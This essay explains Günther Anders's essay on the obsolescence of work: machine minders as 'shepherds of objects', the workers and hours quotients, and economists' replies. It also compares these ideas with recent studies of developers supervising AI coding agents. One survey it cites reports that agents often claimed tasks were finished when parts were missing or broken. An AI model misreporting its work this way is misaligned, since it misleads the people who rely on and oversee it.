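# Günther Anders on the obsolescence of work: automation, machine minding and life without jobs

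## What is the essay, and what did Anders mean by "obsolescence"?

"The Obsolescence of Work" ("Die Antiquiertheit der Arbeit") is an essay by the philosopher Günther Anders (1902–1992), who dated it 1977 and published it in 1980 in the second volume of his main work, *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*. It is about automation, meaning production in which machines both carry out and regulate the process and people at most supervise it. Anders claims that the workers who remain in automated plants become idle watchers of machines, that most other workers become superfluous, and that people cannot bear the free time that results. He did not expect a change of government or of property relations to alter any of this, because he held that capitalist and socialist countries were going through the same technical upheaval.

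Anders was a student of Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, and of Martin Heidegger. He took his doctorate with Husserl at Freiburg in 1924 (Dries 2018, *Günther Anders aktuell*) or 1923 (Fuchs, *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*). His parents were Jewish, and in 1933 he fled from Germany to Paris. He went on to the United States in 1936, stayed until 1950, and then settled in Vienna. In exile he supported himself partly through odd jobs on the West Coast, including one on an assembly line in a Californian factory. The essay on work starts from his memory of that job.

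The first volume appeared in 1956 and deals with people's shame before machines, radio and television, Samuel Beckett's play *Waiting for Godot* and the atomic bomb. The second followed almost a quarter of a century later, although Anders had written much of it before 1960. In the preface to *The Obsolescence of Man, Volume II*, he explains the delay. He had come to think it a luxury to write about humanity's "mere dehumanization" when its physical destruction was a real possibility, so he joined the campaign against nuclear weapons and later the one against the war in Vietnam. He thought his return to theory, rather than his absence from it, needed an excuse, and wrote, "I am too old for praxis." His introduction to the volume, dated 1979, restates the essay's thesis under the heading "The world is overmanned". American managers used "overmanned" to describe a firm with more staff than it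 needed.

The essay has six parts. Anders begins by asking whether today's worker is still a proletarian. He says yes, citing the assembly line, because he judges by how free a person is at work and not by how well he lives. Anders then turns to automation, which he thinks is worse, and the unemployment he expects it to cause. A short third part proposes two ratios for measuring how much human work a society still requires. The next two parts concern leisure, above all sport, where he thinks workers go to recover the effort, rivalry and solidarity that their jobs no longer provide. He ends by calling technology the only real revolution of the age and returns to his opening question, now answering more bleakly that people, as pieces of a world of machines, are proletarians at best.

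### Obsolescence, the Promethean gap and Promethean shame

*Antiquiertheit* sounds odd and old-fashioned even in German. Pollman points out in *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders* that "antiquatedness" would be a more literal translation than "obsolescence". Anders uses the word for the state of people, activities or ideas that the technical world has left behind. Something can be obsolete in this sense without having disappeared. One of his examples in the essay is diligence. For millennia people counted it a virtue, and the school reports of his youth gave it a separate mark. But someone who now spends two hours on a job that takes one merely looks foolish. People can still be diligent, but the kind of work that made diligence worth admiring has gone.

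People themselves are obsolete in the same way. Anders (1956), in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*, compares them to bewildered dinosaurs loitering among their own devices. The cause is the Promethean gap, the distance between what people can make and what they can imagine, feel or answer for. Anders named it after Prometheus, the Titan who stole fire for humankind in Greek myth. His standard example is the hydrogen bomb. People can build it without being able to picture what it would do, just as they can bomb hundreds of thousands of others without being able to mourn them. Marxists had already noticed that ideas lag behind economic conditions. Anders saw this as one case of a much wider problem, in which conscience also lags behind knowledge and the human body behind the machine.

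By 1979 he had added two more versions. One was a gap between production and use, because computers could process more data than people could use. The other was a gap between production and need, because people "can need too little" to keep up with what industry can make. This last version matters most for the essay on work. Anders argues that people once worked to satisfy needs, but that if needs run short, advertising has to create them, and jobs come to depend on its success.

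Promethean shame is the shame people feel at being inferior to the machines they have made. Fuchs quotes Anders's phrase for it, "shame at not being a thing". Pollman retells an example from Anders's Californian diary of 1942. Anders had gone to a museum of technology with a companion. When one of the complicated machines started up, the companion lowered his eyes, fell silent and hid his hands behind his back, as if they were too clumsy to be seen beside it.

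Shame has held up least well of the three concepts, and Anders was among the first to doubt it. In the 1977 essay he writes that workers in automated plants no longer feel it, because some complexes of machines already do the work of 50,000 people and nobody compares himself with that. In a note to the 1979 introduction, he admits that he has never come across the feeling where one might expect it, among ticket clerks who take back a job from a ticket machine. He wonders whether he had presented a postulate as a fact, and keeps only the weaker idea that the situation is humiliating, whether or not anyone feels ashamed. His argument about work can survive this concession because it depends on the gap and hardly at all on the shame.

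### Three industrial revolutions

The subtitle of Anders's second volume, "On the Destruction of Life in the Epoch of the Third Industrial Revolution", refers to the epoch that began with the atomic bomb, whereas most writers use "third industrial revolution" to mean electronics and computers. He thought it superficial to classify industrial revolutions by their sources of energy. On his count, the first began when people started to make machines with machines, at a date he does not specify. The second is the production of needs. (The English translation has "third" here, which looks like a slip, since Anders immediately adds that this stage was not the last.) The third began with the bomb because it was the first product with which humanity could bring about its own end. He considered this revolution final because the danger can never go away, so no other epoch can follow the present one.

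Nothing later can therefore count as a fourth revolution. Anders concedes that several changes would otherwise have qualified, among them the creation of substances not found in nature, such as plutonium, and the use of human beings as raw material, which he dates from Auschwitz. He treats these changes as upheavals within the third revolution, and the replacement of human labour by automatic machines is the fourth he lists.

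This ranking is by kind, not by importance. Anders, who had written about the bomb for twenty years, announces that it will not appear again in the volume, and then discusses the displacement of labour at length. His reasoning seems to be that a world without jobs would still have a future, however wretched, whereas the bomb puts any future in doubt. The scheme is philosophical and would be of little use to an economic historian. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had a simpler one, in which the first industrial revolution devalued the human arm and the modern one would devalue the brain, at least in its routine functions. Wiener's division is arguably more helpful for the question of work.

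### Exaggeration as a method

Anders called his approach "occasional philosophy" (*Gelegenheitsphilosophie*) and in 1956 described it as looking like a cross between metaphysics and journalism. He starts from a particular thing, such as an assembly line or a sports stadium, and moves abruptly to questions of principle. He also exaggerates, and warns the reader that he does. He argues that some phenomena cannot be seen unless they are enlarged, as under a microscope, and that the changes technology makes in people are among them because they are unfinished. To show where these changes are heading, he describes their end point as if people had already reached it.

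The procedure is defensible, but readers have to distinguish the essay's forecasts from its provocations and reports. Anders repeats an unattributed prediction that by the year 2000 most workers will be employed in automated workplaces, and he expects the number of people needed to provide for everyone else to fall steadily towards zero. These are forecasts, which can be checked against later events. Other passages are provocations. He writes that it is "not absolutely impossible" that the gas ovens of Auschwitz would become the model for dealing with surplus people. He also describes Molussia, a country he invented for satire, where a proletariat without work storms the automated factories to get it back. These passages are meant to alarm, and it would be a mistake to judge them as predictions. Anders also reports things, such as a conversation with a worker who was watching a green light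 in a plant at Marl, in the Ruhr. Such reports are evidence, though one worker is a small sample.

Anders's exaggeration makes his predictions harder to test, because an admirer can excuse a failed one as exaggeration and call a successful one prophecy. The fairest way to test him is therefore to reduce each claim to its plainest form first. It would also be wrong to attribute the exaggeration to hatred of machines. Dries, who speaks of "steep" theses, also quotes Anders's remark that the human ability to build machines and be served by them is in itself not monstrous but magnificent.

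### The West German debate on automation

By 1977 West Germans had been arguing about automation for more than twenty years. In *Die Ersetzung des Menschen?*, Hessler (2015) reconstructs the dispute of the 1950s and 1960s, which had begun in the United States, from the journal of the Association of German Engineers (VDI), trade union publications and the press. The fear that machines would replace people was much older, but it now extended to the computer, then called the "electronic brain". Earlier machines had taken over muscular effort, and now it seemed that machines would also take over steering and judgement, and with them the faculty that was supposed to set human beings apart. The politician Carlo Schmid thought the decisive feature of automation was that machines would control other machines.

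At first the engineers were surprisingly frank. A 1954 article in their journal stated that a technical construction could in principle replace a human being, and others said the goal was a factory without people. Within a few years the tone had changed. Siegfried Balke, the minister for atomic affairs, promised that man would remain master of the tools he had made. The sociologist Helmut Schelsky expected automation to humanise industrial work by freeing workers from the rhythm of the machine. Hessler reads these promises largely as self-defence. After two world wars and Hiroshima, engineers felt accused, and they could defend themselves by promising that workers would control their machines.

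Trade unionists, sociologists and journalists instead described bored, isolated people who pressed buttons and waited tensely for a fault. Some also worried about leisure. The economist Edgar Salin doubted that millions of people could live a life of it, and Hannah Arendt, Anders's former wife, warned in 1958 of a society of workers running out of work, the only activity they still understood. So all three of Anders's claims were already in circulation when he wrote the essay, but he was prepared to go further than others. According to Hessler, even the unions did not question automation as such; they wanted a say in how it came about. Anders thought the process unstoppable, yet in 1979 he defended those who fought it against the charge of being reactionary machine-breakers.

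The debate and the essay also use two other terms, rationalisation and technological unemployment. Rationalisation is the reorganisation of production so that the same output needs fewer workers. It can be done through automation, or by timing and standardising each movement, a method the American engineer Frederick Taylor made famous. Technological unemployment arises when machines replace labour faster than new work appears. A country can have a good deal of rationalisation without technological unemployment. West Germany reached full employment in 1961, during the debate, when its factories had in any case automated very little. The union leader Ludwig Rosenberg said in 1963 that the boom was only hiding the effects for a while. Anders believed something similar, and by 1979 he thought the effects were beginning to show, first in the printing trade, where he noticed signs of collective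 fear. His prediction that most workers will become superfluous depends on machines replacing labour faster than new work appears.

### The texts in English

At the end of 2025, the University of Minnesota Press published Christopher John Müller's English translation of the first volume, Anders's *The Obsolescence of the Human* (2025). The essay on work is in the second volume. Someone using the name Alias Recluse posted an unofficial English version of that volume, Anders's *The obsolescence of man* (2015), on the website libcom, working from a Spanish translation. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, still describes only part of the work as available in English, and no publisher seems to have announced an official translation of the second volume.

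The translations therefore differ in vocabulary. The Promethean gap is a "gradient" in Müller's translation and a "disjunction" in the unofficial one, which also has "Labor" in the essay's title where others would use "Work". Much of the text seems to have survived the double translation well enough, and "I sweat, therefore I am" matches the German exactly. Other passages have lost some of their meaning. In the English, man cannot live without labour, "to which he was once condemned", whereas in the German that Hessler quotes, he is still cursed to it. The loss is more serious where Anders describes the people who watch over automated machines. The English version uses "inactivity" for their condition, but on Hessler's account Anders's word is *Arbeitslosigkeit*, a new kind of unemployment that coincides with the working day.

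## What happens to workers who serve machines?

### Who counts as a proletarian?

Anders concedes that, judged by income, hundreds of millions of workers are no longer proletarians. But he judges by freedom at work, and by that standard he finds more proletarians in 1977 than ever before, including the unemployed and nearly all wage workers.

In Marx's usage, a proletarian owns no means of production and therefore has to sell his labour. Anders keeps this criterion but adds that the worker also lacks several kinds of knowledge. The worker cannot survey the whole process in which he takes part. He does not know what the finished product is or what it is for, whether it does good or harm, or who will profit from it, use it or suffer from it. In the Californian factory, Anders and his workmates saw only the fragment that passed in front of them and had lost any wish to see more. Anyone who asked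 an engineer about the purpose of the work would have seemed an eccentric and, a few years later in the McCarthy era, a security risk.

The test explains how a well-paid worker with a car and a television can still be unfree. It is less useful for distinguishing between jobs, because a bank clerk may know as little about the eventual effects of his work as a man on an assembly line. Anders turns to the worker's movements to show why the assembly line is worse than older kinds of work.

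Anders thinks it is wrong to call these movements labour and calls them gymnastics instead. He is playing on *Freiübungen*, the German word for callisthenics, which literally means "free exercises". The movements on the line are "un-free exercises", because the belt dictates them and they stay the same for eight hours a day. A carpenter who makes a table, or a violinist who plays a tune, completes a whole action and can identify with it. The worker on the line repeats a fragment of an action a thousand times and starts again the next morning. Anders illustrates this with Charlie Chaplin's film *Modern Times*, in which a worker leaves the line and his hands involuntarily keep making the same movements. He calls the condition "Chaplinitis".

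Schmitt (2023), in *Emotionen in der Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion*, cites a related remark from Anders's first volume that people come to regard a machine as "theirs" only when the movements it requires have become automatic, by which time they belong to the machine. Schmitt considers it decisive that workers do not notice this happening. If that is right, asking them whether they feel free would not settle whether they are.

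### The shepherd of objects

Automation appears to relieve the worker, and Anders accepts that the work is very easy. The worker sits at his post with the radio playing and watches a green light in case it turns red. A red light would mean a breakdown, which should never happen and hardly ever does, but he still has to watch with the utmost concentration. Anders compares him to Lynceus, the sharp-eyed lookout among the Argonauts of Greek myth. In the 1979 introduction, he adds that only the pay distinguishes this occupation from doing nothing.

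Anders thinks the watcher has lost three things that the assembly line still provided. The first is activity, since he no longer makes even the meaningless movements of the line. The second is an event to work towards. Anders pictures a policeman who paces for hours hoping for a criminal, because only a crime would prove that his job has a point. The third is company. Workers on the line were at least in contact with one another, if only as galley slaves are. The watcher sits alone, may not leave his seat, and can turn for company only to the plant, which is a thing.

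The loss of company has political consequences. Socialists had expected workers to discover their strength by working side by side, but Anders suspects that this idea will mean nothing to people who work alone. "Comrade" and "class consciousness" may become obsolete words. Dawsey points out that Anders was already calling the workplace "the birthplace of the conformist" in 1956, before he wrote the essay, in disagreement with the many Marxists who regarded it as a school of solidarity.

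Anders calls the new worker in the automated factory an *Objekthirt*, a shepherd of objects. The name grows out of a play on the German verb *warten*, which means to wait, but with a direct object means to look after something, as a mechanic looks after an engine. Anders contrasts *Warter*, one who waits, with *Wärter*, a keeper or guard, because the worker is supposed to feel like a guard but most of the time only waits. With *Objekthirt*, Anders also corrects his teacher Heidegger, who had called man the shepherd of Being, meaning that people are there to protect the truth of what exists and not to master it. In an automated factory, people tend equipment instead. Dries cites a blunter term that Anders also used, *Automationsdiener*, or servant of automation.

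Anders ranks machine minding below work on the assembly line. He is now "almost tempted" to call assembly-line work worthy of human beings, because it keeps people moving and gives them at least the semblance of doing something. His own test does not support this ranking, since a man in a control room may well see more of the process than a man on the line and is freer in that respect. Anders objects to the easy job because it lacks effort, and he later expects workers to satisfy their need for effort through sport.

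The American sociologist Robert Blauner also found evidence against the ranking. In *Alienation and Freedom* (1964), he compared printers, textile workers, car workers and operators in chemical plants. Alienation was worst on the car assembly line and lower again in the automated chemical industry, where operators had more control over their pace and more room to move about. Anders's only evidence to the contrary was one conversation in Marl.

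### Is Promethean shame still possible?

In the essay, Anders holds that the watcher no longer feels Promethean shame because the machines' lead has become too great for comparison. The 1979 footnote is more damaging to his theory of shame, because it describes ticket clerks who feel none. He tries to save part of the theory there by suggesting that people ought to be ashamed of putting up with such a position, which would be a second kind of shame. He then concedes that "perhaps, then, this theory of shame has to be revoked".

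The footnote is hard to reconcile with the essay. A clerk and a ticket machine do the same job at the same counter, so the comparison is as close as it could be. If the essay's explanation is right, the clerk should feel ashamed. The absence of shame suggests that it was never common.

### What vigilance research found

Psychologists had studied the watcher's task long before Anders described it. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed signals from submarines, so Norman Mackworth built a test, which he reported in 1948 in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank clock face in small steps, one each second. Twelve times every half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the volunteers had to press a key. They missed about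 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half hour, about 26 per cent in the second, and only slightly more after that.

So people can hardly supply the "utmost concentration" that Anders thinks the job demands. The experiment does not reproduce his factory, though. A double jump is easy to overlook and came twenty-four times an hour, whereas a red light is conspicuous and almost never comes on. This difference exposes a weakness in Anders's picture, because if the worker only had to notice a light, engineers could have replaced him with a buzzer.

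The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that plants kept such people because somebody has to decide what to do once the light has turned red. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which may include the hardest ones. He has to work out what has gone wrong and take over by hand when the process is behaving abnormally and he is out of practice. Bainbridge also noticed that a more reliable system makes this worse, because its operators get fewer chances to keep up their skill.

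She judged such jobs almost as harshly as Anders did. They can combine boredom with heavy responsibility while giving the operator no chance to acquire the skills he needs. But she proposed practical remedies, such as regular periods of manual control and training on simulators. Anders offered none, because he thought the watcher's job no longer involved any skill.

### People who supervise AI agents

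The nearest counterpart to Anders's watcher today is probably the software developer who supervises a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write code, run commands and change files by itself. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use such agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes, then asked them to draw diagrams of how they worked. In the resulting seven-stage scheme, developers plan the task, monitor the agent or wait, review the result, instruct the agent to correct it or correct it themselves, and sometimes update the standing instructions for next time.

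The participants insisted that waiting was different from monitoring. One did other work or watched YouTube while waiting, which is similar to Anders's radio music. Another used the time to plan and hand over more work. Park and colleagues then classified 1,114 remarks from developers' discussions on Reddit. Of these, 366 were about reviewing and 204 about planning, but only 147 were about monitoring and waiting combined. These counts don't measure how developers spend their hours, but they suggest that watching is a small part of what developers find worth discussing.

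Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, drew a similar picture from interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. They distinguish setting limits before the agent starts, planning with it, monitoring it while it runs and reviewing the result. Only the monitoring resembles the job at Marl. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

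*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of these, 83 per cent said agents had reduced their workload, and 72 per cent said they found coding more enjoyable. Yet 63 per cent rated at least five of ten supervising activities as very or extremely demanding, above all understanding code they had not written. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

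These results count against much of Anders's account of the watcher. His watcher waits for a fault that never comes, but the developers have plenty to do, and 41 per cent of them often saw an agent report a task as finished when parts were missing or broken. The evidence on company is thinner. Only 21 per cent relied on another developer to help review the agent's code, but Wu and colleagues have no earlier figure for comparison. One of the Reddit users quoted by Park and colleagues likes to "talk with the model while it's working", which Anders would have recognised as turning to a thing for company.

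Anders's older complaint about the assembly line holds up better. Half of the developers in the survey admitted to sometimes accepting code that they only partly understood, since writing it again would have cost them too much time. Almost as many, 46 per cent, worried that they might have to answer for code they had not fully grasped or had stopped regarding as their own. These developers are skilled, and many enjoy their work, but they are beginning to fail the test of knowledge that Anders applied to factory workers.

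For many developers, watching is still an active part of the job. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57 per cent reported that they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. The figure doesn't show how often developers have to step in, and it may also fall, since some of the Reddit users reported that with a good enough plan they could stop monitoring and leave agents to run for days. If agents become reliable enough for that to be normal, the job will move closer to the one Anders described, and Bainbridge's warning about skills that fade from disuse will apply more strongly.

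### Technology or ownership?

Anders blames technology for the worker's lack of freedom, and he denies that a change of owners would end it. The assembly line requires the same movements in a socialist factory as in a capitalist one, and leaves the worker just as ignorant of what he is making. He thinks talk of humanising work or abolishing alienation is idle chatter as long as technology dominates. Countries still differ because technology arrived in different political and economic conditions. But these differences matter less each year, so the two systems converge.

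Anders did not claim to have discovered this convergence, but he drew a conclusion from it that was awkward for a man of the left. A planned economy might suit technology better than a market does, and a less centralised economy might leave people a few more loopholes. He admitted that the idea sounded "ultra-reactionary" even to him, but thought it would be cowardly not to raise it.

Dawsey objects that Anders treats technology as if it developed independently of capital. Firms shape machines to help them compete, accumulate capital and extract surplus value, the value workers produce beyond their wages. Blaming mechanisation alone leaves out the conflict between workers and owners and makes it unclear who could resist. Dawsey suggests that this may be a "fetishism of technology", an echo of Marx's term for mistaking a relation between people for a property of things. He poses this as an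 open question for socialists.

Anders's best evidence in reply is the Soviet Union, which had abolished private ownership of factories but still put workers on assembly lines. He argues that its celebrated competitions between shifts were contests in which a shift struggled to keep up with a machine that ran faster than those elsewhere. This shows that nationalisation is not enough to make workers free, but not that technology is the cause, because Soviet managers also had output targets and authority over the people who had to meet them. Anders himself writes that higher profits require rationalisation in a capitalist system, which is close to what Dawsey wants him to say.

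Lukoschik (2003), in *Maschinerie und die abgetötete menschliche Tätigkeit*, offers a more ambitious defence, reading Anders as claiming that technology gives human activity its modern form as paid work. In this reading, "machine" includes firms and administrations, which treat people as replaceable parts. Lukoschik supports the claim with the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who argued that complicated machinery needs a secure supply of labour, land and money, so all three had to be for sale. The labour market would then be a result of the factory. But in the passage Lukoschik quotes, Polanyi is describing what followed when the factory system entered a society that was already commercial.

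The survey of developers also gives reason to doubt that a technology dictates one form of work. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers accounted for 27.6 per cent of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between kinds of task accounted for only 2.1 per cent. Most of the remaining variation was unexplained. One developer complained that agents made more work than they saved, and added, "Unfortunately we are very pressured to use it." This pressure presumably comes from employers, clients or competitors.

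Dries recalls that Anders urged workers to resist by adding a "product strike" to their struggles over wages, refusing to make anything whose effects they could not oversee. The ignorance that made them proletarians would thus become a reason to stop work. It is hard to see how the shepherd of objects could take part, however, because if he walked out, an automated plant would go on producing until the next fault.

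## Why did Anders expect work to run out?

Anders thought most people who wanted a job minding machines would never get one, because automated plants would run with hardly anyone in them. He therefore calls the machine minders, or shepherds of objects, tomorrow's lucky ones. By 1979 he could cite a report in *Der Spiegel* that the Japanese company Kawasaki was boasting of an unmanned factory.

### Rationalisation against full employment

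Rationalisation means producing the same output with fewer workers, so only higher output can make up for the lost jobs, and that requires people to want more goods. Anders thinks advertising can create new needs only up to a point. He also holds that jobs are being lost across the whole of industry, so retraining a redundant typesetter is no remedy, because rationalisation is cutting jobs in his new trade too. Anders concludes that no country can have both maximum rationalisation and full employment. He writes that politicians who promise both are either incapable of thinking or demagogues.

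That is too harsh. The politicians he had in mind wanted to protect jobs by raising the technical level of their countries, and this can work for a single country. A country that rationalises faster than its neighbours can take their customers and keep its own workers busy. But this moves some of the unemployment abroad, so the policy cannot work for every country at once.

In Anders's account, managers want to keep their firms running, not to put people out of work, but unemployment follows anyway. A year after the essay, a contributor to the Luxembourg magazine forum (1978) described the same conflict. An employer may have to rationalise even when the displaced workers will find no other work, and can pay little attention to whether this makes sense for the whole economy. The contributor thought governments should set conditions under which what is reasonable for the firm is also reasonable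 for the economy. Anders lacked this confidence in governments and thought it most unlikely that they could preserve even the existing welfare state.

### Jobs as products

Anders also claims that means and ends have changed places. Each worker still sees his job as a means of earning a living, but for society the job has become the purpose. Advertising creates a need for a product, and making the product provides employment. The job is the final product, and the goods are only an intermediate stage. Anders asks what anyone could still want after buying a pen that writes underwater, and he doubts that this cycle can go on for ever.

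He still held this view in 1989, when he wrote that every politician had promised jobs (quoted in Schandl, 2014, *Work will not set you free*). The idea explains why a government may rescue a factory whose goods few people want. It is harder to accept as an account of employment in general, because Anders offers no way to distinguish jobs that meet an existing need from jobs for which someone had to invent the need. In *Notes on The Manifesto Against Labor*, Semprun (2007) objected to a similar claim in a later German manifesto. He thought the claim that technology had made labour superfluous gave technology too much credit, and he doubted that labour survived only by artificial means.

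### The workers quotient and the hours quotient

Anders proposes measuring the decline with a workers quotient (WQ), modelled on the IQ. It is the number of people who must work to provide for one hundred people. At a WQ of 100 everyone has to work, and at 0 machines do everything, as in the Land of Cockaigne, a country in medieval fable where food and drink come without effort. His hours quotient (HQ) is the number of hours a day a person must work to live. Anders expects both to fall together, and the WQ to approach zero in the industrial countries. He adds that socialist states that boast of having no unemployment are only boasting of their technical backwardness.

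He gives no formulas, but the definitions suggest two. If each day a person consumes goods worth *c* and a worker produces goods worth *a*, WQ = 100*c*/*a*. If the working day lasts *h* hours, HQ = *hc*/*a*. The figures below are invented.

| Case | Consumption per person (*c*) | Output per worker (*a*) | Working day (*h*) | WQ | HQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 20 | 8 hours | 50 | 4 |
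| Productivity rises fourfold | 10 | 80 | 8 hours | 12.5 | 1 |
| Consumption also rises fourfold | 40 | 80 | 8 hours | 50 | 4 |
| Consumption stays the same, hours fall | 10 | 20 | 2 hours | 50 | 1 |

In the second case three-quarters of the workers lose their jobs, which is what Anders expects. In the third nobody does, because people consume four times as much. His conclusion depends on needs growing more slowly than productivity, and the joke about the pen does not establish that. He also makes his case harder in the 1979 introduction, where he counts artificially created needs and rising living standards among the things that workers must provide, so the jobs that advertising creates are necessary by his definition.

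In the last case productivity per hour is four times what it was, but the working day has shrunk to two hours, and as many people have jobs as before. German trade unionists had been discussing this remedy for two decades when Anders wrote. *Technischer Fortschritt und Beschäftigung* (1962) had defined technological displacement as the production of a given output by fewer workers *at unchanged hours*. Workers would still need the same daily income from a quarter of the time, and employers would have to agree to pay it. But if hours are shortened, the two quotients need not fall together.

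Anders gives one example of very short hours, a farmer named Groth whom he had read about in *Der Spiegel*. Groth raised two thousand pigs a year with half an hour's work a day and then went hunting. Anders calls this a new kind of unemployment, one that a person can afford, and even a step up the social ladder. Groth differs from a redundant typesetter in that he owns the pigs, which makes the example awkward for Anders, who insists that changes in ownership would make little difference.

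The number of people with jobs per hundred inhabitants gives a rough idea of the WQ, which no statistical office publishes. According to official figures, it was about 42 in the United States in 1977 and about 47 in 2024. Much of the increase came from women taking paid work, some of which they had previously done at home without pay. Even so, the number should not have risen over almost half a century if the WQ was heading towards zero.

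### The economists' reply

Economists explain this by pointing to demand and new kinds of work. David Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, notes that agriculture employed 41 per cent of American workers in 1900 and 2 per cent in 2000. The people who left the land, or their children, found other work, much of it in occupations that had not existed before. Autor also argues that a machine which takes over part of a job can make the rest more valuable. American banks installed hundreds of thousands of cash machines, yet the number of tellers rose slightly between 1980 and 2010. The machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and tellers spent more time dealing with customers.

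Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, distinguish a displacement effect, when machines take over tasks from people, from a reinstatement effect, when new tasks appear in which people have the advantage. They estimate that the two roughly balanced in the United States between 1947 and 1987. Over the following thirty years, displacement sped up and reinstatement slowed, until new tasks made up for only about half of those lost to displacement. Anders was therefore wrong to think that retraining merely moves workers around, because there were new tasks for them to do, though there is no guarantee that such tasks will always appear as fast as machines take over old ones.

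### "No refuge"

Anders knew that industry had absorbed displaced workers before. His 1979 introduction describes the domestic workers and farm labourers whom machines had ruined 150 years earlier and who became the first Luddites, or machine-breakers. He calls it an illusion that, as everyone had assumed, they and their descendants eventually found a place in industry and the matter was closed. He argues that the crisis had only been latent and was now more dangerous, because it no longer affected only a minority and because "this time there will be no refuge".

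He therefore defends workers who want to take jobs back from machines. He thinks they will fail, and finds it Kafkaesque that some are fighting for work on parts for the machines that will replace them. But he reserves his scorn for those who use "Luddite" as an insult. They believe that technical progress is the same as social progress, which he considers the most widespread superstition of the age, common to Marxists and capitalists.

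Anders never explains why displaced workers won't find refuge in new jobs. He mentions unmanned offices as well as factories, and computers that can perform some operations almost a million times faster than people, so he presumably thought that automation would reach the new jobs too. In 1977 that was a guess, since computers could do very little of what a teacher, nurse or salesman did. The argument is much stronger if AI can learn new tasks as quickly as people can. Extra demand would still create extra work, but employers could give it to machines.

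In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), one of the economists behind the earlier reply, considers an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that computers can do all economically valuable work if they have enough computing power. He discloses in the paper that he belongs to an economic advisory council at Anthropic, an AI company. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Bottleneck work includes producing food and energy and advancing science, while supplementary work includes hospitality and crafts. Restrepo proves that as computing power grows without limit, computers eventually take part in all bottleneck work. Otherwise the economy would have ever more of some essential things and a fixed amount of others, and it would be worthwhile to shift computing power to whatever was scarce.

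Labour's share of national income then falls towards zero, much as the WQ does. But people can still find work. Computing power always has some other use, so it is worth paying a person to do work that would otherwise use it. Suppose that replacing an hour of someone's work takes computing power that could produce £20 of goods elsewhere. An employer will pay up to £20 for that hour, however large the economy becomes. Restrepo also argues that total wages cannot fall below their level before AGI, because workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they did before.

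Restrepo's model cannot rule out mass unemployment, because it assumes competitive markets in which everyone who can contribute finds work at some wage. He acknowledges that the argument about the separate zone also fails if its inhabitants have to compete with the AGI economy for land or energy. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, point out that he compares full automation with no automation, so workers might still be worse off than they are today. They also note that his equations treat production and consumption together and assume constant returns to scale, which rules out satiation. His results are therefore not evidence against Anders's claim that people "can need too little", because the model assumes that claim is false.

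Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, treat it as an open question whether people will always have other work to move into. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines master the simpler ones first. If there are always enough more complex tasks, people never run out of work and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit to the complexity of what people can do, and machines reach it, wages collapse. This conflicts with Restrepo less than it seems to, because in his model, too, wages in an occupation can drop suddenly when computers master its last task and the workers lose the premium they earned for being scarce.

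Other economists have suggested where people might still be needed. Thompson and colleagues mention sport, because spectators want to see human beings struggle. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) suggests physical work, which can take far more computing power to imitate than mathematics does. If it takes enough, people will keep doing it for a long time and labour will keep a share of income. Anders, by contrast, expected physical effort to disappear from work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the lasting bottleneck will be checking what AI agents produce, because unchecked work may only look useful. People would then be doing something close to the shepherd's job.

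Thompson and colleagues also think that full automation may be a long way off, because people may still be cheaper than machines for tasks that machines can do. They cite an estimate that, for tasks computer vision could already handle, employers would do better to keep human workers for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

### What became of the forecasts

The prediction that most workers would be in automated workplaces by 2000 was wrong if "automated" means what it does in the essay. By then manufacturing employed well under a third of workers in the rich countries, so most workers would have been elsewhere even if every factory had been automated. The prediction holds if "automated" covers any job that involves a computer. American government figures for 2001 show that just over half of workers used a computer in their jobs, but most of them used it to write, calculate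 or send messages, and very few had the job of watching for a red warning light.

Anders also wrote that the coming unemployment would make the crisis of fifty years earlier "look like child's play". In the early 1930s about a quarter of American workers were unemployed, and the German figure was higher. Neither country has returned to such levels since 1977. Greece and Spain both passed 25 per cent in 2013, but because of a debt crisis, not automation. Anders gave no date, so the prediction could still come true, though readers in 1980 would have expected it to happen sooner.

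### What AI can do, and who has lost work

In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. It measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time managed 2.5 per cent. A high score would support Anders's claim that there will be no refuge, because a single system attempts projects from many trades. But it would be evidence about ability, not employment. Restrepo also distinguishes between what computers could do and what it is economically worthwhile to have them do.

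Studies of employment itself have produced conflicting results. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examined American payroll records from late 2022 onwards. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by more than a tenth relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. Higher interest rates or excessive hiring during the pandemic could also have contributed to the decline among young workers.

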